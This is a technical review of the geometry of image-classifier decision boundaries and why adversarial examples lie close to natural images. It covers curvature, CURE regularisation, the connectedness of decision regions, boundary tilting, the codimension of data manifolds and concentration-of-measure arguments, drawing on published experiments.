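Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier work computed principal curvatures incorrectly. They tested two older formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/radius, and reported large errors for both. The criticism holds for one formula but not really for the other.

Fawzi and colleagues wrote the projection onto the tangent plane as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the normal component only if ∇F has length 1. Otherwise a spurious term remains and can distort the other eigenvalues. For a circle of radius 10, whose curvature is 0.1, the average error was about 31,000. The formula is wrong as printed, although the original code may have scaled the gradient to length 1. Their formula for the curvature in a single tangent direction doesn't use the projection and is correct.

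The other formula, which Poole and colleagues used in 2016, scales the gradient to length 1 and matches the shape operator defined above. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the reported average error is 0.1. The ten-by-ten matrix has nine eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 0. The zero belongs to the normal direction and isn't a curvature, but counting it as a failed estimate of 1 gives an average error of exactly 0.1. All nine reported errors for this formula follow the same pattern, so it gives the correct curvatures when we leave out the zero.

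### Reducing curvature as a defence

If adversarial training flattens a network, flattening alone might make it robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* with a training penalty called CURE. It penalizes the curvature of the loss near each image, which is much easier to compute than the curvature of the boundary itself.

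Their theorem approximates the loss near x by a quadratic function. Let g be its gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian (assumed positive), and c the increase in loss that would change the label. The smallest l2 perturbation then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to 0. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. The bound equals the exact distance if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

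Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation corresponds to the theorem's zero-curvature case, where the distance is c/‖g‖ and a steep gradient is enough to make the network vulnerable. Upward curvature makes it more vulnerable, because the loss then grows faster than its linear approximation.

In one experiment, flattening through adversarial fine-tuning made a single linear step almost as effective an attack as a long search, because the gradient changed little along the way. With l-infinity perturbations of up to 4 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy against the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% against the one-step attack and 56.9% against the 20-step attack.

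CURE takes the gradient at x and again a short distance away in the gradient-sign direction, and penalises the squared difference between the two. Penalising all directions would be expensive, and this one tends to be strongly curved. The comparison of two gradients also avoids the vanishing Hessian of ReLU networks. The researchers applied the penalty for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained, then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a limit of 8:

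| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The jump from zero to around 40% is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go further and say it drives the success of adversarial training. The remaining gap of four to seven points could come from other effects. The penalty may also have changed the slope of the loss, and a change in either slope or curvature would move the boundary.

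*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) retested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The two CURE networks' accuracy under attack fell from 41.4% to 38.5% and from 36.3% to 33.7%, while several other defences lost more than 30 points, so CURE's robustness was mostly real. It was still below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and far below the best CIFAR-10 result in that comparison, 59.5%, which relied on additional training data.

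Researchers have since developed several ways to control curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network to enlarge the radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change. Penalties that need second derivatives are still slow to compute. In experiments on making explanations of a network's decisions more stable, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that training with explicit curvature penalties was about four times slower than standard training.

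Adversarial training remains a leading defence, and curvature now also serves as a warning sign that the training is failing. Training on one-step attacks takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy against the one-step attack rises. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to a loss surface that bends sharply between the image and the point where the fixed step lands. The network learns to classify that point correctly but still misclassifies points closer to the image.

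Their early-warning measure is the cosine between the input gradients before and after the step. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are parallel and the cosine is 1. Curvature turns the gradient, and for a short step the cosine drops below 1 by about half the square of the angle between the two gradients. Training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly diverged. Teymourian and colleagues use a related measure of linearity to shorten the attack step when the surface starts to curve, which prevented the collapse in their experiments.

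## Whether decision regions are connected

Curvature describes the boundary near a single point, so it can't be used to tell whether a region is in one piece. The pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined would be sets of wrongly labelled inputs, cut off from the rest of the region with that label. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) distinguishes such small, isolated regions from regions that protrude from a larger, correctly classified one.

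### Connected and simply connected

A set is connected if a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its points. It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop in the set can shrink to a point without leaving the set. Equivalently, every such loop is the edge of a stretched disk that lies entirely inside the set.

In the plane, a disk is both connected and simply connected, and two separate disks are neither. A ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring.

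In three dimensions, a loop around a missing ball can slip off it and shrink to a point, but a loop around a missing infinite line cannot. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* that, in any number of dimensions d, removing a flat set of d − 2 dimensions likewise leaves a connected space with loops that cannot shrink to a point. A high dimension therefore doesn't rule out holes of this kind.

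### Paths between images

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues tested connectedness by trying to build a path between two inputs with the same label:

1. Take the midpoint of the two inputs. If it has a different label, move it by the smallest perturbation that gives it the right one.
2. Sample points along the two straight segments that join the midpoint to the inputs.
3. If every sampled point has the right label, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

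If the two inputs lay in separate pieces, the procedure would never finish unless the gap between the pieces fell between two sampled points.

The researchers ran the test on CaffeNet with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. Each pair included an ImageNet validation image. The other image was a second validation image with the same predicted label, a picture of something else that a targeted attack had altered so that the network gave it that label, or random noise altered in the same way. They found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight.

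The pairs with an attacked picture are the most relevant to the pocket explanation. If a cat picture altered to be labelled "puma" lay in a pocket of its own, every path from it to the ordinary puma pictures would pass through some other label. The procedure had no failures in 1,000 random pairs, so we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs. The test could still miss a very thin strip of another label separating two parts of a region, or pockets that attacks seldom reach.

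The decision regions are connected but not convex. A random point on the segment between two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while random mixtures of five or more images usually did not.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set the stricter condition that the loss stay below 0.001 along the whole path, so the network gives the class a probability of at least 99.9% everywhere on it. They found the point of highest loss on the straight segment, moved it at right angles to the segment until its loss was low, and routed the path through the new point. For two real images in GoogLeNet, one detour was enough in their examples, but a path from a real image to an adversarial example needed more than one.

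Along the straight segments themselves, with 5,000 pairs of each kind, the median peak loss was 1.79 between two real images and 5.99 between a real image and an adversarial one. These values correspond to class probabilities of about 17% and 0.25%. Adversarial examples therefore seem to belong to the same region as the real images, but the route to them is less direct.

Connectedness may have little to do with training. Vrabel and colleagues also found a low-loss path in an untrained network, and they conjecture that high dimension alone makes such paths almost certain. They base their argument on percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells of a grid link up. In a grid with many dimensions, each cell has many neighbours, so cells with the same label link up easily. They do not present this as a proof, because it treats the labels of neighbouring cells as independent, and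 in a neural network those labels are not independent.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, studied how far a decision region extends. Their algorithm starts at an image of one class, such as a goose, and steps towards an image of another, such as a Scottish terrier. It removes the component of each step along the gradient of the loss, so the network's confidence in "goose" hardly changes. After each step, it makes a small correction to offset any drop in confidence.

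With a ResNet-50, they reached a picture that looks like a terrier to people but that the network labelled "goose" with very high confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight segment between the original goose picture and this one, but fell sharply just beyond the terrier end. The researchers describe the region as star-like, with perhaps as many arms as there are images in all the other classes.

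If straight segments within a region connected one image to every other point in it, the region would be simply connected, because every loop could shrink to that image along those segments. But Balasubramanian and colleagues observed such segments only for the endpoints that their algorithm found.

### A theorem for narrow networks

For some networks, connectedness is a theorem. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected under three conditions:

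- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and the first has no more units than the input has dimensions.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, satisfies this condition.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, as almost all matrices do.

The number of classes doesn't matter, and neither does training.

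The proof works backwards from the output. A feature vector in the last hidden layer gets label j if class j has the highest score. Each comparison with another class restricts the vector to a half-space, so the vectors with label j form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected.

The next steps are to undo the activation function and then the layer's linear map. The inverse of the activation function is continuous, so it keeps a connected set connected. The linear map has full rank and doesn't increase the number of dimensions, so it reaches every point of the layer's space. The points that it sends into the connected set form a copy of that set, extended along all the directions that the map sends to zero, and this larger set is also connected. Repeating these two steps for each earlier layer extends the argument back to the input. *Topological properties of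 basins of attraction* (2020) gives an alternative proof along similar lines.

The last step fails if a layer is wider than the one before it. The linear map then reaches only a flat slice of the wider space, and a connected set can meet a slice in several pieces. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a hidden layer of one unit and another of two units:

- The single unit computes x₁ + x₂ and halves the result if it is negative. Call its output u.
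- The next two units receive u and −u, and each halves its value if it is negative.
- The network chooses class 1 if the sum of their two outputs is greater than 1.

The sum is always |u|/2, so class 1 wins when u is above 2 or below −2. In terms of the input, this means x₁ + x₂ > 2 or x₁ + x₂ < −4. The region consists of two half-planes with a strip of class 2 between them. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", which would leave the region empty.)

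Replacing leaky ReLU with ordinary ReLU can also break the result. In their second example, a ReLU network with two units in every layer satisfies the other two conditions, but its region for class 1 has one piece where x₂ is below 1 and another where x₂ is above 4. Every input with x₂ between 1 and 4 belongs to class 2. The width limit is also tight, because a leaky ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden units learned disconnected regions in a toy problem.

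Most image classifiers violate at least one of these conditions. Many use ReLU, and their early layers are usually much wider than the input. In the CIFAR-100 network that Swaminathan and Akgün trained, the first layer has 64 channels of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 units for 3,072 inputs. CaffeNet uses ReLU, so the theorem doesn't explain the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found in it.

A weaker result does cover ReLU. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. Such a network cannot have an enclosed pocket, although a region may still be in several pieces.

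Nguyen and colleagues consider it a weakness when a network can only form connected decision regions. They trained a leaky ReLU network with 784 hidden units on rotated copies of one MNIST digit, a 1. Copies within 5° of the original formed one class, and copies turned by 15° to 20° in either direction formed the other. The theorem implies that a path within the second class's decision region joins the left-turned digits to the right-turned ones. The researchers found such a path, and it passed through images that looked like the first class but that the network assigned to the second.

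The theorem doesn't imply the conclusion drawn from it, that narrow networks are prone to adversarial examples. It guarantees that a path within the decision region connects any two inputs the network assigns to the same class, but that path need not come close to another class. In 784 dimensions, it could run through images that don't look like any digit.

### Filling loops

A path between two images places them in the same piece of a region but doesn't rule out holes. Swaminathan and Akgün looked for holes by trying to fill loops. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a ring with Fawzi and colleagues' path method. Keeping this loop fixed, they built a surface across it:

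1. Start with a single four-cornered patch, whose points are weighted averages of the four images.
2. Check the labels on a grid of points across the patch, and accept it if they are all right.
3. Otherwise, split the patch into four. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, move it back into the region with a small step like DeepFool's.
4. Repeat this for each new patch, up to 14 levels of splitting. Accept a patch without checking its interior once all four corners have the right label and differ by at most half a grey level per pixel (root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 255).

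A loop counts as filled only if no patch remains unaccepted at the last level.

On ImageNet, they built one loop for each of the 1,000 labels in each of six networks, some convolutional and some transformers. They filled all 6,000 loops, using at most ten levels. The first patch was enough for 41.5% of the loops in Swin-T, a transformer, but for only 6.5% in DenseNet-121, where the average surface had about 24,000 patches.

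On CIFAR-100, researchers compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they first subtracted each class's average score.

| CIFAR-100 networks | Loops tested | Loops filled | Typical share of the first patch with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, two networks | 2,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Random with adjusted scores, two networks | 1,520 | 877 | 7% |

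The other 643 loops reached the last level with patches left over. This doesn't prove that there are holes, because the procedure may have missed a surface that exists. Subtracting the average scores also changes the regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Filling every loop is informative only if the method can also fail, so Swaminathan and Akgün tested it on an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a ring in two coordinates, with no restriction on the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of 0.5, 1, 4 or 12 grey levels, the method correctly left the loop around it unfilled. When the radius was 0.25 or less, it wrongly filled the loop. It filled a loop that did not go around the hole with a single patch every time.

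Half a grey level is coarse compared with adversarial perturbations. A change of that size in every pixel of an ImageNet picture has an l2 length of about 194, whereas the DeepFool perturbations that Jetley and colleagues made for AlexNet averaged 64. An unchecked patch can therefore be wider than the distance from a typical image to the boundary.

The procedure accepted some patches without checking their interiors. This caused few errors, because a two-dimensional patch will rarely point in a direction that leads quickly to the boundary. The researchers resampled two finished surfaces at 8,450 points and found the wrong label at only six, all in unchecked patches. At other resolutions, a few attempts failed because the procedure could not move a corner back into the region. For example, this happened in three of 121 attempts with a limit of an eighth of a grey level.

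The loops also all run through ordinary images, and there is only one per label for each ImageNet network, so holes elsewhere would go undetected.

The surfaces may also leave the range of valid pixel values. Averaging valid images always gives a valid image, so only the corrective steps can cause this. In three surfaces the researchers examined, those steps moved no corner by more than a tenth of the half-grey-level limit. Even so, the experiment tests regions in the space of all numerical arrays, while an attacker has to stay within the valid pixel range.

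### Several pieces inside a small ball

An attacker looks for errors in a small ball around one input. A decision region that is connected in the whole input space can intersect this ball in several separate pieces, because the paths that join the pieces may run outside the ball.

Beise and colleagues built a ReLU network that illustrates the problem. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and its score simplifies to

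F(x) = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − 2 · max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1) − 1/4.

The label is the sign of F. At the origin F is 0.75, so we take "positive" as the correct label there. The positive region is a wedge that opens to the right and has its tip at (−1.25, −0.25). The error set is everything outside the wedge, and it is connected because a path can pass to the left of the tip.

The l-infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). It stops short of the tip, so the wedge cuts the errors inside it into two triangles, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The number of pieces depends on the radius:

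| Radius of the ball | Pieces of the error set inside it |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 2 |
| More than 1.25 | 1 |

The nearest error is in the upper piece, at a distance of 0.69. An attack that enters the lower piece and stays there can find no error closer than 0.75. The square could equally be the range of valid inputs, so pixel limits can divide a region in the same way.

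With more than two classes, the error set can be disconnected even if every decision region is convex. Suppose that three classes have the scores −x₁, 1 and x₁. The middle class wins when x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the error set for an input in this strip consists of two separate half-planes. The error set can also be connected when the region of one wrong class is not, because the region of another wrong class can connect its pieces. Testing each class's region separately therefore doesn't determine whether the error set is connected, even in the whole space.

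The closest measurements count the pieces of decision regions on slices through the input space. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight segments between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. In trained ResNet-18 networks, a segment crossed 3.26 regions on average. The lowest possible average is 1.9 if the ten classes are equally common and both endpoints are labeled correctly, so the segments crossed few unnecessary regions. But these segments are far longer than adversarial perturbations, and pieces that look separate on a slice may join outside it. The researchers consider counting regions in the full input space computationally intractable.

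Paiton and colleagues' measurements between adversarial directions are at the right scale to test whether decision regions are connected, but the evidence is mixed. The distance to the boundary mostly changes smoothly between these directions, which suggests that neighbouring errors often belong to one connected piece. For a few pairs of directions, however, the boundary is much farther away in between, so the two directions could lead to separate pieces.

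No study of a full-sized image classifier has measured how many separate pieces the error set has inside a small ball around an ordinary image, counting only valid pixel values. Nor has any study measured how this number changes with the ball's radius, or how much farther from the image the other pieces are than the nearest one.

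## Why the boundary lies so close to natural inputs

Decision boundaries lie very close to ordinary images. Attacks that changed each image by an l2 distance of at most 0.5 fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every test image, in a space where two random points are about 23 apart. The boundary's curvature and the connectedness of its regions don't explain this, because a flat or curved boundary, with connected or disconnected regions, could still lie far from ordinary images. Some researchers attribute the closeness to the data, which leave the boundary unconstrained in most directions. Others attribute it to high-dimensional space, or to networks that assign far too much of the input space to each class.

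### Tilting along directions with little variation

Tanay and Griffin begin by disputing Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. With more pixels, a small change per pixel shifts the score more, but the score itself grows by the same factor. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of test images took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) in both cases.

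They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so an attacker has to repaint the right half, and the resulting image truly belongs to the other class.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that the boundary lies close to natural inputs because it is tilted. Suppose the coordinate x separates two classes and the data hardly vary along a second coordinate z. Let the classifier's weight vector make an angle θ with the x axis, so that its score is x cos θ + z sin θ. If z is always zero, every angle below 90° gives the same labels. But the distance from an input to the boundary is |x| cos θ, which shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 90°.

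Some variation along z changes little. If both coordinates are normally distributed around zero and v is the variance along z divided by the variance along x, then tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · [arctan(√v · tan θ₂) − arctan(√v · tan θ₁)]

of the data. With v equal to one millionth, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels and brings the boundary about six times closer.

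Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, because a classifier can use low-variance directions to fit a few awkward training images. On the 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two classes' average images grew from 4° under strong regularisation to 83° under weak regularisation, and the perturbations became smaller and looked like noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength.

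They offer tilting only as a hypothesis for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep adversarial examples closer to the data. But if the tilt were only overfitting, removing it should not reduce test accuracy. Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was less accurate than the ordinary one, although the training method could have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

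### The space around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a manifold, a smooth k-dimensional surface in the d-dimensional input space. Its codimension is d − k. A robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a d-dimensional tube, but the training data lie only on the manifold.

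Adversarial training controls the classifier within balls of radius ε around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that n such balls fill at most a share

π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · εᵏn / (volume of the manifold)

of the tube, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. (The theorem assumes that ε is small enough for the tube not to run into itself.) For a two-dimensional manifold, the bound simplifies to 2πε²n/(d · area).

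One of their datasets consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 apart. With 450 training points, balls of radius 1 cover both squares. In 502 dimensions, the same balls fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares, and even 6,498 training points raise that limit only to 10%. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks on this dataset became easier to fool as the codimension grew, as did ordinary networks trained on two concentric circles.

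They also measured the angle between the perturbations for the circles and the normal space, which contains all directions at right angles to the circle. The table's last column gives the share we would expect for random directions.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

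Only the first two rows are good evidence that attacks favour the normal space, because the codimension is high in the others and almost every direction is then close to the normal space. The normal space of a circle also includes the direct route to the other circle, so a small angle between a perturbation and the normal space doesn't prove that the perturbation leads away from both classes.

Errors are avoidable even when the codimension is high. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, works well on the two squares in any number of dimensions. Suppose every point of a square has a training point within distance δ. An input at height ε above the square is then within √(ε² + δ²) of a correctly labelled training point and at least 2 − ε from any point of the other class. With the 450 training points, δ is 1, so the classifier is right for every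 ε up to 0.75. High codimension allows the boundary to lie close to the data, but whether it does depends on the learning algorithm.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, showed how a network can end up with such a boundary. Their network has one hidden layer of m units,

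N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

and the sign of N(x) is the label. The weights wᵢ start at random values with variance 1/d per coordinate, and training adjusts only these. The output weights uᵢ stay at ±1/√m. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions.

Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to wᵢ. This sum lies in P, so the part of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its random starting value. This part does not affect the score of any training input, but it changes the score once an input leaves P. The support vector machines of Tanay and Griffin avoided this problem because their weight vectors never tilted along directions in which the training data did not vary.

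If k units are active at an input x in P, the slope of N at x in directions orthogonal to P is at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and the data fill a tenth of the dimensions, this bound is about 0.47. For an input with a score of 1, a linear estimate then puts the boundary within a distance of about 2. By comparison, an input with coordinates of size 1 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has length about 55.

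A steep slope alone doesn't prove that there is an error nearby, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that changes the label. Up to its sign, its direction is the same for every input in P, which makes it another source of shared adversarial directions. Its length is at most

8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

for a positive score, where k′ is the number of active units that push the score towards the other label.

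This theorem is much weaker in practice than the linear estimate. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which for 3,072 inputs allows at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and push the score in the right direction, the bound for a score of 1 is about 48, almost the length of the input. The researchers consider the limit on width an artefact of their proof.

They also tested the mechanism more directly in experiments. They projected MNIST images onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks with smaller and smaller initial weights in the first layer. Smaller initial weights moved the boundary farther away in directions orthogonal to the data, and unrestricted attacks also needed longer perturbations. Attacks within the data's subspace were hardly affected. In theory, an l2 penalty also helps, because it shrinks the untrained part of the weights by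 a constant factor at every step.

Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the images also vary a little in other directions, so training also changes the weights in those directions. The theory is harder to apply to convolutional networks because their first-layer filters process small patches. Patches from real images probably vary at least slightly in every direction, which would leave no part of a filter untrained.

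### A boundary that clings to the images

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training has two phases. In the first, the boundary quickly moves close to the manifold of natural images and follows it. In the second, it slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

We can picture natural images as a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered over it. A vertical wall between the two classes would have to follow a complicated outline. Shamir and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn a nearly horizontal boundary that dips slightly below the cats and rises slightly above the guacamole. The shortest perturbation that crosses this boundary then goes straight up or down. It is small, and it looks like noise because it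 is nearly perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures.

The model also offers an explanation for a puzzling 2019 experiment. Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image so that one network mislabeled it, then trained a second network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second network still classified many unaltered images correctly. In the dimpled model, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat image, and the attack moves the image down by 2ε. The second network learns to label the altered image guacamole, so its boundary passes about ε above that image. This boundary is also about ε below the original cat image, so the original still gets the right label.

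Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. They expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples until the shortest route across the boundary runs partly along the sheet. This would explain why perturbations that fool robust networks look more like the target class.

Jetley and colleagues found that networks classify ordinary images with many of the same directions that attacks exploit. This is difficult to reconcile with the model, because networks should not need those directions if perturbations are perpendicular to everything that distinguishes real images.

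### Errors among realistic images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They then confined the attack to an approximation of the manifold and still found errors, which no account based on directions away from the data can explain.

They regard robustness on the manifold as essentially the same as generalisation, since an on-manifold error is a mistake on an image that could have been in the test set. They also found that more training data improved a given network's generalisation without making it less robust to ordinary attacks. On-manifold errors and errors under ordinary attacks therefore seem to have different causes. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' experiment, in which smaller initial weights helped against attacks that left the data's subspace but had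 almost no effect on attacks within it.

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that none of the off-manifold accounts rigorously explains why networks tolerate large random noise. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations. When the random perturbations were five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one of them caused an error for 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, at least one caused an error for 41%.

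The objection is easy to answer, because almost every random step runs nearly parallel to a flat boundary, whatever brought the boundary close. But the networks are less tolerant of noise than a flat boundary predicts. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, 2,000 random steps of ten times that length should cause an error for about three images in 100,000, yet the observed share was 41%. The boundary could bend around the images, or the attack could have overestimated the distance. An overestimate by a factor of about 1.6 would be enough to explain the 41%.

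### Concentration of measure

If an input has n pixel values between 0 and 1, the possible inputs form an n-dimensional cube. The plane where the values add up to n/2 cuts this cube in half. A random point's signed distance from the cut has a standard deviation of 0.29 for every n, while the typical distance between two random points is √(n/6), which grows without limit as n increases. In high dimensions, almost all points are therefore much closer to the cut than to each other. Concentration of measure is the more general fact that almost the whole cube lies within a short distance of any set that fills at least half of it.

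Shafahi and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give a corrected version of the theorem. It makes two assumptions about a class:

- Its inputs are spread over the cube with a probability density of at most U.
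- The classifier assigns the class's label to less than half the cube's volume.

A random input of this class is then either misclassified already or has an error within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3% in any number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, ε = 1 is a change of only 0.018 per pixel. No training method could prevent these errors, because the theorem applies to every classifier that meets the second condition.

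However, the guarantee depends heavily on U. At ε = 1, it disappears once U exceeds about 145, and a class that uses only half the range of each of eight pixels has a density of at least 256 somewhere.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most and least, and computed λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n. For VegSeed, a collection of seed photographs, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

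With a λ of 0.80 in 3,072 dimensions, the box fills about 10^(−1067) of the cube. The theorem then gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about λ/π, or 0.25. A change that large can turn any picture plain grey, whereas real attacks need changes of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or less.

Part of the rise in λ may come from the method. The researchers needed more images than dimensions, so they expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and a sample with barely more images than dimensions tends to look flatter than the class really is. But the theorem already fails at the lowest resolution, where this problem is small.

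With tight packing, this proof that errors are unavoidable no longer applies, but a robust classifier can exist only if the classes are also far enough apart.

### Higher resolution, smaller changes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested the effect of dimension directly. They shrank the images in three datasets to four resolutions and trained 192 classifiers, using four network designs with and without defences. For each classifier, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks on Food-30, a set of food photographs, and adds the corresponding l2 lengths.

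| Pixels per side | Ordinary, mean squared change | Ordinary, l2 length | Adv. trained, mean squared change | Adv. trained, l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 13.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 316 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.97 |
| 128 | 4.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.49 | 149 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.71 |
| 256 | 2.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.64 | 86.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.12 |
| 400 | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.91 | 56.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.22 |

The researchers conclude that errors become easier to produce as the dimension grows. The change needed per pixel does shrink, but the l2 distance to the boundary increases. Under the cube theorem with a fixed U, the l2 distance would stay the same, and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold from the lowest to the highest resolution. The measured change fell about eightfold for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about sixfold for the adversarially trained one.

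When Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits, the change needed to fool the network barely fell. Their enlarged digits contained no new detail apart from some added noise, whereas the larger photographs contained more detail, and networks may learn to rely on fine detail that small changes can disrupt. Consistent with this, the largest fall was for ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which AI generator made an image and the clues are faint. The number of values a network receives cannot be the whole explanation, because one design, based on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the change needed to fool its undefended version on Food-30 still fell more than sixfold with larger pictures.

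The study also covers attacks that force one particular wrong label. If the target class fills at least a fraction V of the cube, concentration limits the extra l2 distance needed to about √(ln(1/V)/π). This limit is 0.86 when V is a tenth and 1.48 when V is a thousandth.

The researchers call this extra length negligible in high dimensions because they let the l2 length of the untargeted perturbation grow with the dimension. But the ordinary ResNet-50's untargeted perturbations had lengths of 0.41 to 0.91, so adding 0.86 could double or triple them. The theorem also still assumes a bounded density. The researchers argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a fair share of the cube, but their own measurements undermine this, because real images fill so little of the cube that accuracy on them hardly limits how a classifier divides the rest.

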